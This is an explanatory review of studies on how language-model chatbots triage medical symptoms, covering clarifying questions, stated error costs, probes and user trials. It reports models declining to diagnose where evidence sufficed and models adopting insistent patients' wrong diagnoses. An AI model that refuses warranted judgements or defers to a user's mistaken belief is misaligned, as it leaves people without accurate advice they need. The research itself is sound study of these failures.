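The figures for unnecessary care overstate the problem. In 74 of the 123 rounds that could count as unnecessary care, the patient hadn't yet given enough information, and some of those patients did turn out to need a doctor. The advice in those rounds came too early, but it might not have been a false alarm.

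### The questions that models didn't ask

In rounds that required a question, the models took the right action only 33.5% of the time with the safety prompt and 19.0% without it. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away, which happened in 338 of 814 answers with the prompt.

The other answers may also have contained questions, because the scoring counted any answer that recommended seeing a doctor as a recommendation, even if it also asked something. That is a strict rule, since a user can make an appointment and answer a question too. The researchers' reason is that people who have been told what to do may leave before they mention the detail that would have changed the advice.

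A question is needed if its answer could change the advice. In the dizziness example, weakness on one side of the body would make the dizziness an emergency, while a skipped meal and a quick recovery might mean the person needs only food and rest.

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a precise test using medical scoring systems. One, CHADS2, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being at least 75, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

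An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so no further answer can change the result. Someone with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could have anything from 1 to 4 points. In general, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals still possible, and let θ be the threshold. The information is sufficient when:

S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ

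If neither holds, the doctor has to ask. If either does, withholding the judgement in order to ask more is hesitation.

Thresholds in triage are rarely this clear, but the same reasoning applies. The 58-year-old with blood in his stool should book an appointment this week whether or not a relative has had bowel cancer, so a chatbot that withheld its advice until he answered that question would be hesitating. It would have good reason to ask how heavily he is bleeding, because heavy bleeding would send him to hospital tonight. It could also warn him to go to hospital if the bleeding is heavy, and give the rest of its advice without waiting for an answer.

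By this standard, the models in *CARE-Bench* asked at the wrong times as well as too rarely. Without the prompt, only about a third of the answers scored as requests for information came in rounds that required one. The rest came when the patient had already said enough. With the prompt, the share of well-timed requests rose to 72%. This may be the prompt's clearest benefit, because needless questions became rarer while the models asked more necessary ones.

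Models can judge much better whether they have enough information when they have time to reason. Watanabe and colleagues gave five models pairs of cases and asked which case in each pair already contained enough information for a decision. GPT-5.5 chose wrongly 34.2% of the time with reasoning switched off and 1.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Guessing would have been wrong half the time. The task was easier than triage, however, because the models knew the scoring rule and that exactly one of the two cases was complete.

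The study also found that adding one relevant fact to an incomplete case made the models more likely to treat it as complete, even though it still wasn't. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3%. A patient who gives many relevant details but leaves out the decisive one may therefore get a premature answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found a similar pattern with ambiguous questions on general topics. Models often recognised the ambiguity but rarely asked about it, and giving them background documents made them less likely to ask.

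Models ask questions readily enough when their job is to interview the patient. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) had models interview simulated emergency patients whose details came from real hospital records. Each model had learned a little over half of the facts that the patient could report after six questions, and between 58% and 68% after ten. The models in *CARE-Bench* seem to have more trouble noticing that a message calls for a question than thinking of one.

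Telling models to be careful about missing information doesn't fully solve this. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models that had been told not to assume anything they hadn't been told about the patient, and to clarify when they didn't know. Every model still made at least one error in more than a third of its answers to 171 patient questions. Those errors included moving on to the next step of a procedure too soon, so the figure isn't the rate at which models failed to ask a needed question.

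### Confidence and red flags

A model that missed an emergency would do less harm if it at least sounded unsure, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether models do. They had 11 models read completed triage interviews from 1,013 emergency visits. The models assigned each patient one of five urgency levels and gave a probability for each level. The researchers counted an error as severe when the hospital had placed a patient in one of the two most urgent levels and the model chose one of the two least urgent.

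For most models with enough severe errors to compare, confidence was at least as high on these errors as on correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two newest commercial models in the test, were less confident when they made severe errors. This is encouraging, but it is a difference between averages, so an individual severe error could still come with high confidence. The hospital's levels are an imperfect standard. The researchers cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% of patients received the wrong level.

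Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, gave GPT-4o-mini symptom descriptions in Japanese and had it choose among ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. In six scenarios with red-flag symptoms, which signal possible danger, the model chose an action that was not urgent enough in 99.7% to 100% of answers, depending on the settings. It usually chose self-care for a sudden severe headache, for a swollen face with throat discomfort, and for bleeding that was hard to stop.

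The test is weak evidence of what a chatbot would tell a patient. Harada instructed GPT-4o-mini to behave as a layperson, not a clinician, so it may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do. The same model recognised 62 of 63 urgent messages in Zhou and Li's study, which gave it instructions for triage. GPT-4o-mini is also small and old. Harada based the acceptable answers on the Japanese literature on emergency care and did not have clinicians judge the cases.

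The model raised no false alarms in the milder scenarios, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A clinic visit was among the acceptable answers, so only advice to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance would have counted as a false alarm.

Two of the audit's findings are still useful. Many of the red-flag answers recommended immediate action, but the action was only self-care. ChatGPT Health's explanations of the asthma case were similarly more urgent than the letter it chose. When Harada reduced the randomness in the model's output, its answers to the red-flag cases became far more consistent but no safer, so getting the same answer twice from a chatbot is not evidence that the answer is right.

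### How far to trust the error rates

*CARE-Bench* depends heavily on GPT-5.5, which rewrote the original exchanges as staged cases, reviewed its own drafts, coded every answer, and was also one of the 11 models tested. A doctoral student in public health checked the cases flagged in the review, and a medical trainee handled those that needed clinical judgement. Most of the correct actions come from the original clinicians' advice, which gives them some independent support, but no panel of experienced doctors confirmed them.

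GPT-5.5's coding of the answers looks fairly reliable. Two people independently coded 120 answers and agreed with GPT-5.5 on the action in 95% and 85% of them, and on whether the advice was urgent in 99% and 95%. GPT-5.5 showed no sign of favouring OpenAI's models, though the sample was too small to rule out a slight preference.

The 300-token limit, about 225 words, is a bigger problem for some models. It cut off many answers, and a model that explains before it recommends could lose its recommendation. The researchers found 539 of the 5,918 answers (9.1%) in which the limit might have turned a correct answer into an apparent miss. These included 61 of Gemini Pro's 538 answers and 21 of GPT-5.5's, so the real gap between the two may be smaller than the one in the table. HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model, missed 86% of urgent rounds without the prompt, but 500 of its 538 answers over both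 runs were incomplete, so that miss rate isn't reliable. Nobody has yet published a rerun with a longer limit.

The patients reveal the next piece of information whatever the model has just said, while real users may ignore a question or stop replying. The test also has few examples of some kinds of user. With the prompt, the models missed 66% of urgent rounds when a parent was asking about a child or other relative in their care, compared with 22% when patients wrote about themselves. Only 23 of the 269 rounds came from parents, so a few hard cases could explain the gap, but the gap is worth testing properly because parents often ask chatbots about sick children.

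OpenAI's own evidence on asking questions is more favourable. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists recognising when more context is needed among the company's aims for health answers. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant, a version of the model built for quick replies, with doctors who wrote answers to the same conversations. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI found that the model failed to ask for context less often than the doctors did. This is consistent with *CARE-Bench*, because doctors who have to write a single reply may also skip questions, so a model could do better than they did and still ask too rarely.

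The published *CARE-Bench* results do not cover two models that appeared after the tests: the version of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* and Claude Fable 5.1, released in September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The public half of the test and the scoring code are free to download, so anyone with access to these models could measure their error profiles.

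## An experiment in telling models which error is worse

The safety prompt in *CARE-Bench* instructed models to answer safely but didn't specify how many false alarms were acceptable to avoid one miss. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published an experiment in which the prompt gave an explicit ratio for how bad a miss was compared with a false alarm. A model that uses the ratio should flag more people when misses are worse and fewer when false alarms are worse. The four models tested did this reliably in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording.

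All four models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B come from Meta. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Each model read the records of 768 women from the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, public data on a Native American people in Arizona. Each record listed eight facts, including age, blood glucose and body mass index. The model had to rate the woman's risk of developing diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW. The dataset shows which women developed it within five years.

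The researchers added a sentence to each record giving one of 11 cost ratios. These ranged from treating a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm to treating a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss, with the two errors equally bad at the midpoint. They worded the sentence in three ways. The original version used the terms "false negative" and "false positive" and explained them. The second used only plain descriptions, such as missing a patient who will develop diabetes. The third compared a missed diagnosis with an unnecessary alert.

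### What the models did with no stated cost

Without a cost in the prompt, all four models leaned towards HIGH. Llama-3.1-70B had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a false positive rate of 0.53. Of the 768 women, 268 tested positive for diabetes, a base rate of 35%, according to OpenML, a public dataset repository. The next table applies each model's rates to 1,000 women like these, of whom 349 have or will develop diabetes and 651 won't.

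| Model | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.72 | 342 | 469 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 307 | 332 | 42 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.95 | 0.62 | 332 | 404 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.53 | 325 | 345 | 24 |

More than half of every model's alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable, and which model is best, depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is five times as bad, Llama-3.1-70B does the least harm, with 24 misses and 345 false alarms for a total of 24 × 5 + 345 = 465. If a miss is ten times as bad, Qwen-2.5-7B does the least harm, although it is the smallest model and raises the most false alarms. If the two errors are equally bad, all four models do worse than a program that always answers LOW, which would make 349 errors.

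As with the English cancer referrals, some of these are false alarms only in the statistical sense, because the woman's risk really was high.

The alarms would be correct much less often in most other populations, where diabetes is less common. *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians* (Rogers, McCall and colleagues, 2025) points out that papers using the Pima data often overlook how common diabetes is among the Pima. If 10% of people had diabetes and the error rates stayed the same, about 16% of Llama-3.1-70B's alarms would be correct, down from almost half.

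### The mirror test

To test whether the models used the stated costs, Liu and colleagues compared small ratios with large ones. When the cost of a miss rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, the model's answers should shift towards HIGH. When the cost of a false alarm rises from 2 to 20 times that of a miss, they should shift towards LOW. The researchers call this a mirror test because the two shifts should be opposite. If a model reacts only to the bigger number, its answers will shift the same way both times.

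The models assign a probability to each possible answer, so the researchers could measure a shift even when the answer itself didn't change. A combination of model and wording passed if most of the women's records shifted the right way on both sides. The two larger models did well with the original wording and badly with the others:

| Model and wording | Costlier miss: records that moved towards HIGH | Costlier false alarm: records that moved towards LOW |
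|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 62.4% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, third | 19.8% | 97.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, original | 94.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, second | 74.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, third | 0.3% | 37.4% |

The last row shows the strangest result. When the stated seriousness of a missed diagnosis in the third wording rose from twice to 20 times that of a false alarm, Qwen-2.5-32B became more likely to answer HIGH for only 2 of the 768 women.

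The two smaller models failed with every wording. With the original wording, raising the number from 2 to 20 increased Qwen-2.5-7B's odds of answering HIGH by about 31% on average, whichever error the number described. If someone told such a model that a wasted journey would cost them ten days' wages, it might send them to hospital more readily, even though they want fewer false alarms.

A second test used all five unequal ratios on each side and checked whether the model's leaning towards HIGH changed in the right order. Only the two larger models passed both tests, and only with the original wording. Llama-3.1-70B got the order broadly right on both sides for 78% of the women, and Qwen-2.5-32B did so for 85%.

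Some of the failures with other wordings were only partial. When the researchers compared ratios of 2 and 10 instead of 2 and 20, Llama-3.1-70B moved the right way on average with all three wordings. But the tests are easy to pass, because they check the direction and order of the shifts and not whether they are large enough. Even with the original wording, the larger models' operating points were close together whether the models were told that misses or false alarms were worse.

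The sentence about which error is worse changed the models' answers, often in the wrong direction, and the direction varied with the wording. Ignoring that sentence would have been a defensible literal reading of the question, because the prompt asked about risk, and a woman's risk of diabetes doesn't depend on which error is worse.

### Information that doesn't govern the answer

Liu and colleagues also looked inside the models for information about which error was worse. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. They averaged the lists separately for prompts in which misses were worse and prompts in which false alarms were worse, and drew a line between the two averages. They then tested whether the position of a new woman's list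 along that line showed which error was worse in her prompt. Researchers call this tool a linear probe. They built a second probe in the same way to distinguish women who developed diabetes from those who didn't.

The probes detected both kinds of information. In the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, the first probe identified the worse error perfectly. However, the two kinds of prompt were worded differently and early layers mostly reflect the text, so this probe may have detected only the wording. The risk probe's result is more informative. Given one woman who developed diabetes and one who didn't, it ranked their risk correctly 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, which is about as well as conventional statistical methods do on this dataset.

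The models therefore had the two things a good decision needs but seldom combined them correctly. In Llama-3.1-70B, between 68% and 94% of the internal response to a larger number was the same whichever error the number described. This matches the failures in the mirror test.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. There was some sign that the two larger models did use it. When their internal numbers for a woman shifted more between the two extreme ratios, their answers about her also tended to shift more (the correlation reached 0.73 in Qwen-2.5-32B). But a correlation doesn't show that one shift caused the other. To test that, researchers would have to change the internal numbers and see whether the answers changed too.

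In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested ways to correct triage errors in Qwen 2.5 7B. Of 400 cases, 144 involved a hazard such as an overdose or anaphylaxis, and the model's answers identified 65 of them. A probe of the model's internal numbers separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly. Yet when the researchers shifted those numbers towards the pattern typical of correct detections, the strongest shift corrected only 19 of the 79 misses and made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Two other methods produced no net gain on the same model.

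The probe may have had an easier task than the model. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that only told the two sources apart would rank a hazard above a harmless case about 83% of the time. The probe's score may therefore overstate how much information about the hazards the model contained.

### Whether newer models do better

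The diabetes experiment used a single dataset and models from 2024, and it did not let them reason step by step before answering. The dataset is also famous, and *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular datasets verbatim, so the four models may have seen these women's outcomes in training. If they had recalled many of those outcomes, though, the risk probe should have beaten conventional methods.

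Newer models follow a stated cost ratio much better, at least when they can reason. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* took the cases from the ChatGPT Health test and asked each model, in separate queries, how likely the patient was to need emergency care and what it would recommend. Comparing the two answers showed the probability at which a model began to refer patients, and so the cost ratio that its choices implied.

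The researchers then told the models how bad one error was relative to the other, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded with little or no reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but by too little. With no stated ratio, the models' preference for avoiding misses ranged from moderate to strong and changed with the amount of reasoning.

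The same researchers argue that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from how it weighs misses against false alarms by default. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the product, that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it referred correctly rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The result is promising, but the emergencies were the same two illnesses as before, and the researchers couldn't test the product itself. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same false alarm rate, so a new threshold wouldn't have fixed the whole problem.

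Earlier results were more mixed. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks, including one on diabetes. Telling the models how bad each type of error was usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. GPT-5's decisions moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

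Asking a model how it weighs the errors didn't help much in predicting its decisions. The cost ratios the models reported for the task as a whole predicted only 24% to 58% of their decisions, while ratios inferred from their behaviour predicted 61% to 82%. The models could also decline to diagnose. Without a stated cost, several of them did so almost every time in some tasks, which was hesitation where the evidence supported a judgement.

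Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on reasoning in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They tested six small current models on decisions in medicine, finance and other fields. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Step-by-step reasoning cut this to between 5% and 8% in three of the models. The other three still erred often, but extra training on such decisions helped them. The improvement with reasoning suggests that the one-word answers in the diabetes experiment explain part of its poor results. The three newer sets of findings share several authors, so they aren't fully independent.

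A separate group, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), found almost no response to stated penalties in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They gave models hard exam questions and let them decline to answer. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, yet models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash kept answering nearly everything. GPT-5-mini did respond in the triage cases when told which error was worse, so the kind of choice seems to matter as well as the model. Choosing between two courses of action may be easier for a model than declining to answer.

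A developer can avoid some of these problems by asking the model only for a probability and using ordinary software to apply the threshold. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct rule to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, its average loss at high penalties fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on their scale. The developer should get the probability before telling the model how serious each error would be, because in the tests on small models, adding that information shifted the stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation when the models answered directly.

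*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* reports that most of its models ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a stated 20% risk might really be 5% or 40%. It suggests choosing the threshold from local cases that doctors have reviewed, which can correct for a consistent bias. A clinic in the city and one in the village could then use the same model with different thresholds.

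## The Oxford trial: what people do with a chatbot's suggestions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, scored what people decided after using a model, whereas most of the tests described so far scored what a model wrote. The University of Oxford led the trial, and Nature Medicine published it in February 2026. It asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a set of symptoms and to choose what care they needed.

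Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. For each scenario, they agreed on which of five options was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E, or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario. The scenarios also described the person's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

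The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate at a little under half.

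With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of five or six percentage points in the choice of care, so it is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

Some of the publicity went further than the results. On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports that for naming conditions but not for deciding where to seek care. In a University of Oxford announcement (2026), Rebecca Payne, one of the researchers, warned that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous because it may fail to recognise when help is urgent. That is true, but the control group chose the wrong care just as often.

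### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the correct answers disappeared:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a user | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
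| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The first loss happened because the models received less information. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out important information. In 7 of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One user with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about stomach pains but didn't say where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion.

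The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that users seemed to be responsible for about half the mistakes. If that figure comes from the 16 incomplete first messages, the claim is too strong, because such messages don't always lead to mistakes.

The models also misread what users told them. In two of the 30 conversations, a model focused its response on a term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In one conversation, a model recommended that a user in Britain call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

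The second loss was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in at most 34% of final answers, so at least half of the people whose chatbot had named one left it out. Some may not have recognised it as the best explanation, and others may not have bothered to write it down, since the study paid £2.25 and asked for the conditions in a free-text box. But low effort can't easily explain why the control group did better, because it had the same pay and answer box.

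Users may also find it hard to tell a good medical answer from a bad one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. The lay sample was very small and consisted mostly of young women in Europe. But in the Oxford trial, too, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had done no better than that group.

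The best-known pair of conversations in the trial concerns the bleed around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first that this might be a migraine or tension headache, and suggested a dark room and painkillers. It told the second to go to the emergency room. Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences".

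However, the difference in wording was medically important. Only the second person wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, the warning sign that the patient left out in Sivanathan and colleagues' example. GPT-4o was right to treat that message as more alarming. Its mistake was in the first conversation, where it offered false reassurance without asking how the headache began, even though the symptoms could already have meant meningitis. Asking would probably have been enough to get both people to hospital.

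### When a list of conditions is an alarm

The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Users named fewer conditions in their final answers, 1.33 on average, and 38.7% of these were on the lists. That is only slightly better than the 34% or so they would have got by picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

The need to list several possibilities only partly explains a low share of correct suggestions here. Someone with a new symptom usually has one illness, so a sensible list of four possibilities will contain three that they don't have. But the doctors' lists already included several plausible explanations for each scenario, and a chatbot's suggestion counted as correct if it matched any of them. The method may still have made the models look worse than they were, because the researchers had GPT-4o extract every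 condition mentioned, which could include one that the chatbot brought up only to say that it was unlikely.

The 34.0% figure combines false alarms with false reassurance, so it would also be wrong to count all 146 incorrect suggestions as false alarms. Suggesting pneumonia to someone with a cold would be a false alarm, while suggesting a migraine to someone with a bleed in the brain would be false reassurance.

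Whether a list of possible conditions frightens someone depends a lot on how the chatbot presents it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that search results can put severe or unlikely conditions first and increase health anxiety. A chatbot can do the same. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 people in Germany as they used either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, to assess a written case. One was fairly sure the case wasn't urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Another saw so many possible diagnoses that they would have gone to a doctor very quickly, before they went "crazy".

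Ada attached a frequency to each possible cause. One participant read that a broken ankle bone was the cause in 4 out of 100 people and chose the most likely explanation instead. Frequencies let Ada include a serious condition without it dominating the list. They could also reassure people too much, since 4 in 100 is above the threshold at which an English GP would refer someone for suspected cancer.

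A list of conditions is therefore a reasonable way to express uncertainty when it includes roughly how likely each one is and what the person should do about the serious ones. Without that information, it tends to alarm people, as in Mayo Clinic's example of the tired person. For the 58-year-old with blood in his stool, the chatbot could reasonably list piles, infection, inflammatory bowel disease and cancer, but the list would help him only if it came with the advice to book an appointment this week. The chatbot could leave out any condition that is very unlikely and wouldn't change what he should do.

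### People who start out too relaxed

Participants in all four groups of the Oxford trial tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended. Using a chatbot made little difference. A randomly chosen GPT-4o user would have picked more urgent care than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% means no difference. The researchers didn't consider this gap statistically significant.

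An alarmist chatbot would not necessarily leave such people too alarmed. Suppose the 58-year-old is convinced he has piles and plans to ignore the bleeding, but a chatbot tells him to go to the emergency department tonight. He thinks that is excessive, but it worries him enough to ring his GP in the morning, so bad advice has led to the right decision. A more anxious man would have followed the advice and gone to the emergency department that night.

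Kopka and colleagues found a clearer shift towards higher urgency in a randomised trial with 600 people. Each participant read a case based on a real patient's own description, judged how urgent it was, saw a reply from either ChatGPT or Ada, and judged again. Of the 299 who saw ChatGPT's reply, 39 then judged the case more urgent and 11 judged it less urgent.

Their overall accuracy barely moved, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but that hides a change in both kinds of error. The published percentages work out to these numbers of people who were right:

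| What the case needed | Before seeing ChatGPT's reply | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| A doctor, but not as an emergency | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 |
| Self-care | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 |

After seeing ChatGPT's reply, people missed five fewer emergencies and raised ten more false alarms. Most people would accept two unnecessary trips to the doctor to avoid one missed emergency, so this is an improvement under almost any plausible weighting of the two errors, even though accuracy fell slightly. But the drop in missed emergencies is small enough to be due to chance, and if emergencies were rarer among real users, false alarms would outnumber avoided misses by more than two to one. Ada did better on the mild cases, where the number of people who recognised that self-care was enough rose from 16 of 122 to 45.

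At first, the German participants overestimated urgency and the British ones underestimated it. This difference probably comes from the cases they were given and has little to do with nationality. Participants can't underestimate the urgency of a case that needs only self-care, because there is no less urgent option, and they can't overestimate the urgency of one that needs an ambulance. About 40% of the German answers were for self-care cases, while the Oxford scenarios included several dangerous illnesses, such as pneumonia and a blood clot in the lungs. A developer who wants to know whether users are too anxious or too relaxed therefore has to test them on the mix of cases that the chatbot receives.

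Of 36 participants who were right at first and then saw incorrect advice from ChatGPT, 22 kept their original answer. They saw only a screen showing the reply, though, and a live conversation might have been more persuasive.

### When the patient has already chosen a diagnosis

Users can steer a chatbot's answers as well as misunderstand them. One participant in the Oxford trial asked a leading question about whether the symptoms could be related to stress. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, Journal of Medical Internet Research, June 2026) tested what happens when a patient keeps insisting on a wrong explanation.

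GPT-4o mini simulated the patients, using 1,273 cases from a set of US medical licensing questions. In the neutral version, the patient gave every detail equal emphasis. In the insistent version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, stressed whatever fitted it and played down the rest, but still mentioned the facts against it. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

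All six models did worse with an insistent patient, by between 7 and 39 percentage points. The share of their errors that matched the patient's belief ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with the third expected if the models had chosen among the three wrong answers at random.

Warning the models didn't help much. Telling them to watch for the patient's bias improved some and made others worse. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

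Zuo and colleagues had more success when they passed the finished conversation to o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and let it choose the answer:

| Model that talked to the patient | Its own accuracy, neutral → insistent patient | o1-mini's accuracy from the same kind of conversation, neutral → insistent patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% → 25.0% | 78.5% → 63.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% → 47.5% | 77.8% → 67.2% |
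| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% → 65.8% | 81.0% → 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% → 73.8% | 85.2% → 72.8% |

The researchers say that this arrangement recovered most of the accuracy lost to bias in every model but GPT-4o. That overstates its effect on bias, because much of the gain comes from giving the decision to a better model. Even with o1-mini deciding, an insistent patient still lowered accuracy by between 5 and 15 points. When o1-mini also held the conversation, the drop was only about 2 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%. The weaker models may have agreed with the patient during the conversation, giving o1-mini a record that already favoured the wrong answer. If so, it is safer to use the stronger model from the first message.

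This could push triage towards false reassurance for the man who blamed heartburn for his trouble swallowing, or towards a false alarm for someone convinced they had a brain tumour. Zuo and colleagues measured only whether the answer was correct, so the study doesn't show which is more common. Relatives' comments had a similar but less consistent influence in the tests of ChatGPT Health and other models.

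There is good reason to doubt that the exact figures from Zuo and colleagues apply to real patients, because they relied on simulated patients and licensing questions. Bean and colleagues found both to be poor guides to how real people do. When they repeated their own trial with simulated participants, these named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their performance on a scenario did not predict how well real people would name conditions, and only weakly predicted how well they would choose care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The danger Zuo and colleagues describe is plausible, but a real patient might drop a belief after one good reply, or defend it more cleverly than GPT-4o mini did.

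### Old models and imagined symptoms

The Oxford participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that current models make far fewer mistakes in potentially urgent situations and are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should reduce the first loss in the trial, which was caused by missing information, but they wouldn't necessarily help users recognise a correct suggestion.

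An expert quoted in Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* calls the comparison between models alone and models with users somewhat misleading, because people with chatbot experience had probably written the direct queries. The models alone actually received the doctors' complete scenarios, an even bigger advantage, since patients don't describe their symptoms that completely. The 94.9% is best understood as what the models could do with perfect information, and the comparison between chatbot users and the control group doesn't depend on that figure.

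The participants weren't ill, either. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, pointed out that people may ask about invented symptoms differently from their own. A person with a real headache knows whether it began suddenly, but participants had to look for that detail in a page of text. Real patients are also frightened, which could make them seek care sooner or describe their symptoms badly. It is hard to say whether the trial made chatbots look better or worse overall.

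Google has since run a much larger study with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four questioned the user for several turns, though one offered possible diagnoses as it went along. Participants could later report a doctor's diagnosis, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions.

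All four interviewing versions did significantly better than the one led by the user, with accuracy about 28% higher on average. It made little difference whether the chatbot followed a doctor's standard questions or chose its own. This is strong evidence, from people describing their own illnesses, that chatbots should ask questions first. Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot, although they might have done better if they could have asked their own questions.

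The study provides much less evidence about what users did next. It didn't compare people who had the chatbot with people who didn't, or assess whether the advice led anyone to the right level of care. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, so the accuracy figures leave out most people who never saw a doctor, including anyone the chatbot had wrongly reassured. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users, which explains the first loss but not the larger second one.

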